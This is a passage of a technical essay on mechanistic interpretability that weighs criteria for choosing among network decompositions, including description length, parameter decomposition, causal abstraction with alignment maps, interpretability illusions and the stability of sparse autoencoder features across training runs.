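Sparsity ignores the cost of a large dictionary, and description length is an attempt to include it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who has the dictionary. For each active feature, the sender must say which one it is and how strong it is. The number of bits per activation is therefore at most about

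L0 × (bits per strength + log₂ of the dictionary size).

The best SAE, on this view, is the one with the shortest message among those that reconstruct within a chosen error.

An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs about 1,405 bits to describe an activation, while sending the 768 raw numbers would take 5,376. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active feature, so it shortens the description only if the L0 falls to 62 or lower. A dictionary with one entry for every possible stretch of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1, but each entry needs a very long label. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. The higher figure comes from multiplying two terms that the formula adds. Both figures are higher than the SAE's, though Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the comparison is a little unfair,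 since the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The SAE that gave the shortest description learned features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned features close to whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments.

Minimizing description length also selects the three arrows that the network uses. If a feature is active on a fraction *p* of inputs, saying whether it is active takes −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits on average. In the second version of the example, A and B are each active half the time and take 1 bit each, while C is active a quarter of the time and takes 0.81 bits, for a total of 2.81 bits. With AB in the dictionary, there are four features, each active a quarter of the time, and the total is 3.25 bits.

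It gets them right partly by luck, though. Suppose the same network is fed text in which A and B usually appear together, so that each occurs alone on 5% of inputs, both occur on 40%, and C occurs on the remaining half. A message using the three arrows now takes 2.99 bits and one using the four takes 2.54, so the shorter message includes AB, although the network hasn't changed. Ayonrinde and colleagues present choosing the shorter message as a rule for deciding when splitting is worthwhile, and it is a good rule for compression. Always using the network's own training text could make it less arbitrary, but the rule would still measure how often A and B occur together, whereas the pluralist wants to know what the network does with them.

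The result also depends on how the sender encodes the message. The figures above assume a separate signal for each feature. If the four cases are equally common, a sender who encoded the features jointly would need exactly 2 bits with either dictionary, and there would be no reason to prefer three arrows. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate signals on the ground that people can't keep track of every combination of features and so need to understand each feature on its own. That is a fair requirement for an explanation, but it comes from the limits of readers. *Sparse but Wrong* also objects that the method can't pick an L0 in practice, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and for a fixed dictionary size the error changes with the L0.

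### Making the parts add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition requires the components to sum to the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al.) introduced this requirement as faithfulness, along with minimality (each input needs few components) and simplicity (each component spans few layers and directions). Braun and colleagues chose these three because together they amount to a short description of the network's mechanisms. They reject a neuron-by-neuron description, even though it would be perfectly accurate, because it would be needlessly long and many neurons do several jobs.

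Faithfulness, the requirement that components sum to the network's weights, excludes as little by itself as perfect reconstruction did, because for any weights W and any list of numbers P of the same length, P and W − P sum to W. It matters because it limits which components can be added to a decomposition. An SAE can add a feature for the pair AB to its dictionary and keep A and B. But if one weight component already does everything the network does with A, and another does everything it does with B, a third component for the pair would make the total too large. Braun and colleagues expect this to prevent feature splitting. In their example, a layer applies one simple linear operation to many kinds of text. A transcoder can describe the layer with an ever longer list of specialised features, while a single weight component accounts for the whole operation, so there is nothing left for more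 components to do.

Even with this cap, more than one set of components can meet the requirements. Suppose A and B are perpendicular, and the weights write an output u when A is present and v when B is present. We can split the weights into one component for A and one for B. We can also split them into a component that reads A plus B and writes half of u + v, and another that reads A minus B and writes half of u − v. Both pairs sum to the same weights, and their components are equally simple. The first pair needs one component when A or B occurs alone and two when they occur together. The second needs two when either occurs alone but only one when they occur together, because A minus B is then zero. If the three cases are equally common, minimality favours the first pair. If A and B nearly always occur together, a plain count of components favours the second. The choice therefore still depends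 partly on the text, though it is much less free than with an SAE, which can simply add parts.

The original method, APD, worked only on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, and only in a narrow range of settings. In particular, someone had to choose in advance how many components should be active, which repeats the L0 problem. Its successor, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, does not require this choice. It gives each component an importance score between 0 and 1 for each input, then multiplies the component by a random number between its score and 1. Training pushes the scores down while keeping the output the same. A component with a score of 0 can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a related method called Local Loss Landscape Decomposition looks for sparsely used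 directions among the weights by reconstructing gradients, which measure how a small change to the weights would affect the output.

The latest version, from Bushnaq and colleagues, replaces random removals with adversarial ones, chosen to do as much damage as possible. Suppose the output breaks only when ten particular components all fall below a tenth of their strength. Random numbers between 0 and 1 will produce that combination about once in ten billion tries, so a random test would probably never find it. The new method also adds a remainder so that the components sum exactly to the weights, and training penalises the remainder's size. On their small, four-layer language model, they report less feature splitting than with transcoders and a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction under standard training. These are the developers' own comparisons on a single model.

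The network's weights, and the effects of removing some of them, meet the demand that reasons be facts about the network better than anything based on counting active features. But the analyst still decides how much each requirement counts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges in a footnote that the properties can trade off against each other, so the researchers put numbers on how much they care about each.

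Those numbers also affect whether more than one decomposition survives. In the toy models, the methods aim at a single known answer, and if they found one as clearly in every real network, pluralism about weights would be hard to defend. But a layer whose linear operation uses ten directions on every input can be decomposed into one large component, which is best for minimality, or ten small ones, which is best for simplicity. A pluralist can accept both, since the large component is the sum of the small ones.

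## How much does success under causal intervention rule out?

Reconstruction and sparsity measure how well a decomposition describes a network's activations. This is why the combined arrow AB scored better on them, even though the network handled A and B separately. To find out what a network does with a part, researchers change the part while the network is running and watch the output.

### Ablating, patching and steering

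Suppose a language model reads "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to" and correctly continues with "Anna". To ablate part of an activation, a researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, sets that part to zero (or to its average over many texts) and then runs the remaining layers. If "Anna" becomes less likely, the part mattered for this prediction.

Patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces the part's value with one from another run. The researcher runs the model on "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a drink to" and saves the activation at the same layer. She then reruns the original sentence with the saved value in place. If the model now answers "Tom", the part she copied carries whatever distinguishes the two sentences at that layer. Patching has an advantage over ablation because the saved value comes from a normal run, while zero may be a value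 the part never takes in one.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, or holds a feature at an unusually high value. Templeton and colleagues raised a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum. Before the change, the model said the best way to get to a nearby grocery store was to walk. Afterward, it said to walk across the bridge.

None of these rules out AB. When A and B are both present, the larger dictionary has a single active part, AB. Ablating it leaves an activation of zero and silences the neurons for both A and B, as someone who treated the pair as a unit would expect. Removing A alone silences only the neuron for A, so the three-arrow dictionary passes that test too. To reject one of the dictionaries, a researcher would have to commit to an account of the whole computation and say in advance what each intervention should do.

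### A network and an algorithm side by side

Causal abstraction provides such an account. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, pairs its variables with parts of the network, and checks whether changing a variable and changing its paired part have matching effects.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two comparisons agree.

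Suppose each object is 0 or 1, so an input is four digits. One small network for this task has four units in its first hidden layer. For the left pair, one unit computes the first digit minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by zero. The other two units do the same for the right pair. Both left-hand units are therefore zero exactly when the left pair matches. Later units compute the answer from the four values. The algorithm's left comparison corresponds to the two left-hand units, and its right comparison corresponds to the other two.

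Now swap the left comparison between two inputs:

| Run | Input | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no | yes | no |
| Base with the source's left comparison | | no | no | yes |

Both inputs produce "no" alone, but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. The base run gives the network's four units the values 0, 0, 0, 1, and the source run gives them 1, 0, 0, 0. Copying the first two values from the source run into the base run gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and the network outputs "yes". If the network had merely memorized its answers, there would be no particular reason to expect its output to match the algorithm's prediction.

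Geiger and colleagues state the general requirement as an equation:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω turns *i* into the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running it.

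Real networks seldom meet this perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If there are two equally common answers, guessing would give an IIA of about 50%.

### Alignment maps

Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network that learned the pairs task from examples. Researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to any groups of neurons in this network, but they found a match after rotating the activation space, which means measuring activations along new perpendicular directions.

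The alignment map, φ, is the function that does this rewriting. For example, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) as new axes, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), and an activation of (2, 1) from another input becomes (2, −1). Replacing the 5 with the 2 from the other input gives (2, 0), and undoing the rotation gives (1.2, 1.6), which goes on to the later layers. Both neurons' values have changed, but the activation has moved only along the first direction. An alignment map is therefore a way of decomposing activations, with some of the parts assigned to an algorithm's variables.

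Researchers usually find φ with distributed alignment search. They keep the network's weights fixed and train φ on many swaps so that the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's prediction. IIA measures how often the outputs match on swaps held out from training. This method is risky because φ is trained on the same answers it is supposed to find in the network.

The severity of the risk depends on how flexible φ is allowed to be. If φ is the identity map, the parts are individual neurons. If φ is linear, in practice a rotation or reflection, the parts can be any set of perpendicular directions. If φ is non-linear, it can bend the space in any invertible way.

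### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ may be any reversible function, causal abstraction excludes almost nothing. Given five assumptions, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task:

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, as with all finite strings of text.
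2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the rest of the network give that answer as its clear favourite.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable, in an order that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
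5. The network answers every ordinary input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable, and prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

The proof works through the network layer by layer. For each layer, it lists every activation that the layer can produce without intervention and gives each one a code, a list of numbers as long as the activation itself, such that no two codes share a number in any position. Such codes always exist because there are more real numbers than activations to encode. Any one number in a code then identifies the whole activation, and hence everything the algorithm would have computed from that input. So one can assign the left comparison to the first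 position in the code and look up its value from the number there.

Next, we swap the first number between two codes. The result mixes numbers from two inputs, so it isn't the code of any ordinary activation, and in constructing φ we can choose which activation it turns back into. Suppose the algorithm predicts "yes" for this swap. By the third assumption, some activation makes the later layers answer "yes", and because a network's output changes smoothly, so do uncountably many activations close to it. We pick one that is still unused and let the mixed code turn back into it. Doing the same for every other mixture makes every swap give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

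All the computation on the left and right pairs happens inside φ. The network supplies only a record of its input and an activation for each possible answer. The fifth assumption still requires an algorithm to agree with the network on ordinary inputs, so one that solves a different task would fail. But a researcher could check that agreement without examining the network's internals.

### Alignment with untrained networks

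The proof shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained different kinds of alignment maps, using small reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones.

They began with the pairs task and a three-layer network that solved it almost perfectly. Using the neurons untransformed generally gave the lowest IIA. Linear maps worked better, but their IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, as earlier researchers had also found. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the drop with linear maps may not show where the network keeps its comparisons.

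They then applied non-linear maps to a copy of the network with random weights. This copy couldn't do the task, yet the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the network violates the fifth assumption and its inputs are continuous. The result suggests that the problem extends beyond the theorem's conditions.

One algorithm, which copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step, had an IIA of around 50% with every kind of map. Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign that the maps must be contrived. But Sutter and colleagues learned good maps for the other two algorithms, which were more plausible, and their further experiments suggest that the third failed because the map was too small. The information about the first object did seem to be in the activations.

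The other experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which are available at many stages of training. The task was to finish sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with a non-linear map at the middle layer, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size. Full training made the alignment worse in the 31-million and 70-million models. This may be because their activations had come to vary along only a few directions, which made the information harder for φ to use.

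The 410-million-parameter model began to get the sentences right only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA from the start of training. Maps of one or two layers reached perfect alignment later in training. Linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting and say the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low. Their other maps did work on held-out swaps, so testing on more examples of the same kind wasn't enough to expose the problem.

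The check proposed earlier was to run the same test on a network that has learned nothing. A score fails this check if an untrained network can match it, so a high IIA is no reason to accept a decomposition unless something limits φ.

### An older version of the problem

Philosophers met the same difficulty decades ago with physical objects. According to an early theory, a physical system runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's states in the right order. Geiger and colleagues recount how Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that such pairings are far too easy to find. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures. If a program goes through state 1, then state 2, then state 1 again, one can label the rock's condition at three successive moments 1, 2 and 1. By this standard, the rock runs that program and every other three-step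 program.

David Chalmers replied that each of the several components of a program's state must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and that these parts must affect one another as the components do, even in situations that never arise. This was supposed to exclude the rock, because it has no separate parts that would respond in the right way if someone interfered with one of them.

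The alignments in the theorem appear to meet Chalmers's requirements. Each variable has its own position in the code, and the swaps test combinations that never occur when the network runs normally. Geiger and colleagues call the result an even stronger triviality argument than earlier ones, and suspect that it applies to most causal accounts of what it is to run a program.

One can still object that the positions in a code aren't "parts" of the network, since they exist only after φ transforms the activation, perhaps unrecognizably. Requiring parts to be neurons would block the proof, but it would also rule out the alignment that researchers found in the trained network for the pairs task, because that alignment needed a rotation. Any limit a pluralist puts on φ must therefore fall between allowing arbitrary scrambling and requiring neurons.

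### Why only linear maps?

Most researchers restrict φ to linear maps, for which the theorem's problem doesn't arise. Avoiding the problem is a poor reason on its own to adopt this restriction, but there are better ones.

Each layer of a network first takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so anything a weighted sum can pick out is available to the next layer in one step. Neuroscientists use a similar argument when they look for information in brain recordings. Geiger and colleagues also list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax in which linear maps were enough. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though such models do have features that need several dimensions at once.

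A rule that φ must be linear would exclude the correct account of some smaller networks. Csordás and others trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. A vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its length encoded the symbol's place in the list. When the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along one line, so no choice of directions could separate them.

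The case for linear maps is also partly circular. The Pythia results seem to support it, since linear IIA followed the model's real ability while the eight-layer map scored highly throughout. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't formalize it. Linear IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task itself.

Researchers had an almost identical argument about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may compute the property itself even when the network doesn't represent it. Proposed solutions included testing how much a probe could memorize and choosing the probe with the shortest description, but researchers never agreed on one.

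Assuming linearity is justified for a given network when there is evidence that the network passes the information on in linear form. This evidence is fairly good for language models. Assuming linearity for every network without checking is a convention.

### Prediction as the test

Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible map makes the two match, however contorted the map. Such a map would let someone control the network in all the ways the algorithm describes. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

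They compare the pairs algorithm with a second circuit. This circuit also compares the left pair, but it then computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, without comparing the right pair separately. One can still recover the missing comparison, because the right pair matches exactly when the left comparison and the final answer agree. This translation loses no information, so the second circuit counts as implementing the pairs algorithm.

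Most people would say that the second circuit does something different from the pairs algorithm. The two differ in what an intervention requires. Setting the left comparison to "match" in the pairs algorithm means changing one value. In the second circuit, one must fix the left comparison and also replace the rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the right pair, which is closer to rebuilding the circuit than to adjusting one of its parts.

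Geiger and colleagues trace the intuition to what people want from an explanation. People who have seen a small sample of a system's behaviour usually want to know what it will do with other inputs, or after more training, rather than have an account of one fixed list of behaviours. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with pairs of shapes and faces. Someone who thinks the child makes two separate comparisons should expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows too, as long as she can tell "up" from "down". If she fails, she represents sameness of faces at best.

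There is some evidence that this works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others, who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, checking whether a price lies between two numbers is the same problem in Canadian dollars as in Turkish lira, and models tended to get the new version right when they fitted it to the old template.

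Generalisation is a better reason than tidiness for restricting φ. A map that relies on features of the activations that the network itself uses should keep working when the inputs change, as in the test with new names, while a map that is really a lookup table should not. On this view, linear maps are often a good choice because they often generalise. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

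Two difficulties remain. The analyst chooses the new inputs, and a map might fail on new names just because its training data contained too few names. Accuracy also can't be the only standard. Suppose a network follows the pairs algorithm except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with that mistake written into it would have a higher IIA, but we could no longer say that the network had gone wrong there. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler, slightly less accurate algorithm may explain more. So there is no fixed IIA below which a pluralist should reject an alignment.

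### Interpretability illusions

Even linear maps can mislead. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and others argued in 2024 that swapping part of an activation can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which the swap changes the output as predicted but does so by activating a parallel pathway, and the swapped part isn't what normally controls the behaviour.

A swap can succeed perfectly at a layer that plays no role in the model's answer. Suppose one layer's activation is (1, 0) when the answer is "Anna" and (−1, 0) when it is "Tom", and the model gets its answers by a route that bypasses this layer. No later layer uses the first number. The second is always 0 when the model runs normally, but later layers would answer "Tom" if it were −1. Swapping the two activations' components along the direction halfway between the axes turns the "Anna" activation into (0, −1), and the model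 says "Tom". Copying over the whole "Tom" activation would have left the answer unchanged, which is a useful warning sign.

Wu and others replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causation. If a cause is whatever changes the output when manipulated, the halfway direction is a cause and there is no illusion. That definition is enough for a researcher who only wants to control the model. But a pluralist who says the direction is a legitimate part of how the model picks a name is making a further claim, which is false in the two-number example.

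The swap in this example ends in (0, −1), an activation that the layer never produces without intervention. The proof of the theorem likewise sends every mixed code to an activation that no ordinary input produces. By contrast, the swap in the small network for the pairs task ended in 1, 0, 0, 1, which the network produces unaided when its input is 1, 0, 0, 1. Requiring swaps to end near activations that the network normally produces would therefore rule out the illusion and block that particular proof. The requirement would still need a threshold for nearness, and some legitimate swaps might fail it.

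### What an intervention licenses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The bottom rung covers associations, for example that activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, for example that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers counterfactuals about single cases, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt that it answered. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on the rung above.

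Ablation, patching and steering belong on the middle rung. If patching a set of components changes the answer, those components are sufficient to shift it, on average, for the prompts tested. They may not be necessary, since another pathway might have the same effect, and they may not be the only mechanism. Joshi and colleagues endorse an existing recommendation to patch in both directions. This means copying activations from a run that gave the right answer into a run that didn't, to see whether they restore the right answer, and then copying the other way, to see whether the right answer is lost.

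They also ran a pilot study of how researchers describe their results, using 186 claims from 50 papers. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. For instance, a paper might describe a patching result with the verb "encodes" or as the discovery of "the" circuit. However, verbs are only a rough guide to what a researcher meant.

Joshi and colleagues are perhaps too pessimistic in calling counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. Unlike a patient, who can take a drug only once, a neural network can be rerun on the same prompt with a component removed and everything else unchanged, to see whether it would have refused. The hard part is deciding what "removed" should mean (setting the component to zero, to an average, or to its value on another prompt) and showing that the component represents refusal rather than something that usually accompanies it.

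Steering is the weakest of these tests, although researchers rely on it heavily to confirm what SAE features mean. A language model usually writes a feature's description from texts on which the feature fires, so the description gives no information about how the feature affects the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. Basic extraction and steering worked, but the effects depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. If a feature passes at one strength and fails at another, the result depends partly on which strength the analyst chooses.

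### Applying the three demands

A constraint must exclude some decompositions for reasons that concern the network, and it must leave more than one if pluralism is to hold. If the alignment map φ is unrestricted, requiring success under intervention excludes nothing. Limiting φ to linear maps excludes much more. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, the naming algorithm had a nearly perfect linear alignment only after full training.

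Instead of requiring maps to be linear, a pluralist could use an untrained copy of the network as a control, and count an alignment only if the same kind of map does clearly worse on the copy. The eight-layer map fails this test on the 410-million model, because it scores as well before training as after. Linear maps and non-linear maps of one or two layers pass. The limit on φ would then come from comparing two networks, not from a general theory of how networks store information. It would still be a matter of degree, since someone has to choose how large the difference must be.

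Several alignments can succeed under causal intervention. In the pairs task, linear maps aligned the early layers about equally well with an algorithm that makes both comparisons and with one that makes only the left comparison and does the rest in one step.

The shorter algorithm is a less detailed version of the longer one, so accepting both is no more controversial than accepting a neuron and its ion channels. The second circuit is a real rival, because it never compares the right pair. The translation that made it match the pairs algorithm isn't linear, since no weighted sum of the left comparison and the final answer shows whether those two agree. A limit on φ can therefore separate accounts that conflict while keeping those that differ only in detail. It won't always do so. Méloux and others found that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align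 with different parts of it.

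## Should a decomposition come out the same when the method is run again?

An earlier section proposed a rough check on any constraint, in which we keep the network fixed, change an arbitrary setting such as the random seed, and see whether the verdict changes. A stability test applies this check to the decomposition method. The researcher trains a second SAE on the same network with a different seed and checks whether it learns the same features. She needs no labels or proposed algorithm, so she can test a whole dictionary at once.

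### Matching one dictionary to another

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,040 in the next. Researchers match features across runs by comparing their directions with cosine similarity. For example, (1, 0) scores 0.8 with (0.8, 0.6) but only 0.6 with (0.6, 0.8). Researchers usually count two directions as the same feature if they score at least 0.7, so only the first pair matches.

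A score of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but that is still much closer than chance would usually produce. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. Even the closest of 16,384 random directions would usually score below 0.2.

The simplest way to pair features is to match each one to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several features may then share a neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods and got almost the same set of matched features.

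Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule, counting a feature as shared only if the weights that detect it and the direction that adds it back both matched the same feature in the other run, each with a score of at least 0.7. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features, compared with the 30% already mentioned for larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B.

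They then trained seven more SAEs. With nine to compare, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some features might stay unmatched however many SAEs were trained.

Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description accurately predicted where it fired. Its nearest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose infer that any single run probably misses a number of interpretable features.

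An unmatched feature may be an accident of training, a genuine feature that the other dictionary was too small to include, or one way of dividing something that the other run divided differently. A pluralist wants to reject only the accidents, but can't tell from the match rate how many there are.

### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They used the same activations in the same order for every SAE and varied only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction whose similarity to it was at least 0.7. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 has a reappearance rate of 0.8.

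On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The researchers called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%, which here means four runs or fewer. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% fell in between, though the researchers describe these as relatively few. Features in this middle group must reappear in roughly 60% of the other runs on average to produce the overall rate of 75%.

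Stable features contribute much more to the reconstructions than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by deleting features of each kind. Because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while deleting the stable ones lowered it a lot. GPT-2's next-word predictions followed the same pattern when they fed it the altered reconstructions.

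But these are averages over a lot of text, and a feature that fires on one token in 550 can't affect such an average much. So although the results show that unstable features matter little overall, an unstable feature could still be important on the few inputs where it fires.

Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Unstable features tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

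### Different directions in the same subspace

Suppose one run returns the three axes of a three-dimensional region, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run returns (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No direction in the first set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the second, so by the usual rule no feature reappears. But each set has three perpendicular directions, so either set can rebuild any activation in the region if strengths can be negative. Both runs found the same subspace (all the points reachable by adding multiples of a set of directions) and divided it differently.

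Sparsity would favour the first set if the activations in this region lay along the axes. If they pointed evenly in all directions, sparsity would favour neither set, and the result would depend on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The subspace that best fitted the unstable features from one run fitted those from other runs almost as well. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions alone. It worked nearly as well on a run it had not been trained on, so unstable features must occupy much the same part of the space each time.

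They then tested whether crowding alone could cause the effect, using an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs trained on sums of eight features found the unrelated features almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The researchers say this shows a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

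Given these results, a pluralist can require legitimate decompositions to agree on subspaces but let them differ on the directions within each one. A dictionary would then fail if its features covered a subspace that other runs never found, but not merely because it split a shared subspace into different directions.

How much this excludes depends on the size of the subspace. Any two dictionaries that can reconstruct every activation span the whole activation space, so they agree on it automatically. Agreement on a plane in 32 dimensions would be impressive, because two random planes there hardly overlap. In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or between 450 and 500. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of an arbitrary direction's squared length. A pluralist should therefore ask for more overlap than chance would give,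 and even then, dictionaries can differ a great deal within a subspace of 450 dimensions.

### Concepts with no natural axes

Some concepts may have no preferred directions to find. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at how Llama 3.1 8B represents things that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. The activations form smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, and the days of the week form a loop. The shapes also affect the output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to that of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

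An SAE can represent a loop by covering it with local detectors that each respond to one stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. For example, if the loop is a circle in a plane, one run might put three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another puts them at 60, 180 and 300. Every point on the circle is a weighted sum of the two nearest arrows in either set. If activations are spread evenly round the circle, the two dictionaries reconstruct equally well and are equally sparse. But each arrow is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of 0.5, so a stability test would find no features in common between the runs.

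The first set of arrows is the same as A, B and C in the earlier example, where the activations lay along three lines that sparsity could detect. A circle has no such lines, and Bhalla and colleagues say that different seeds may therefore give "different but equally valid decompositions".

This is a good argument about ideal tilings, but real SAEs often don't produce them. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often represent part of a shape with more detectors than it needs and mix these with features that span the whole shape. Dictionaries from two seeds may therefore differ in quality, and a pluralist would need to check how well each one covers the shape before treating them as equally good.

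### Do the effects agree when the directions don't?

Another option is to require different runs to agree on what their features do to the output. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, claim to have found such agreement. They trained small networks to solve six physics equations, such as the one for how heat spreads, with three networks per equation and three SAEs per network. Each network takes a position and a time and returns a value.

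The SAEs' directions agreed poorly, with an average similarity of about 0.35 between two SAEs for the same network after the best one-to-one matching. Only 1% to 2% of features passed 0.7. The researchers then removed single features from the activations and measured the share of positions and times that contained 80% of the change in output. A smaller share means a more concentrated effect. For the heat equation, the share averaged 0.165 for SAE features and 0.70 for components found by principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions along which activations vary most.

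Patil and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that this localisation is a property of the network and not of any particular SAE. They measured localisation with only the first of the three SAEs for each network, and compared networks trained from different seeds. To show that the result holds when the SAE changes, they would have had to repeat the measurement with the other two. They also say that the spread between network seeds was below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in the table they cite are 0.11 to 0.33, though these may include differences between physical quantities as well as between seeds.

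The idea is still worth testing. In the three-axis example, deleting the whole region has the same effect whichever set of directions one uses, but the effect of deleting a single feature generally depends on the set. If SAEs with different directions gave equally localised effects when researchers deleted one feature at a time, that would be a surprising fact about the network.

### Stability from the method

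Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, would return almost the same directions and almost the same strengths on every input, apart from the order and sign of the features. They describe this as a prerequisite for finding a network's true features, because two runs that disagree can't both have found them.

That argument assumes there is a single list of true features. A pluralist can reply that two runs might disagree because each has found a different legitimate decomposition. Even for a monist, the argument can only show error when runs disagree, since two runs can agree and both be wrong.

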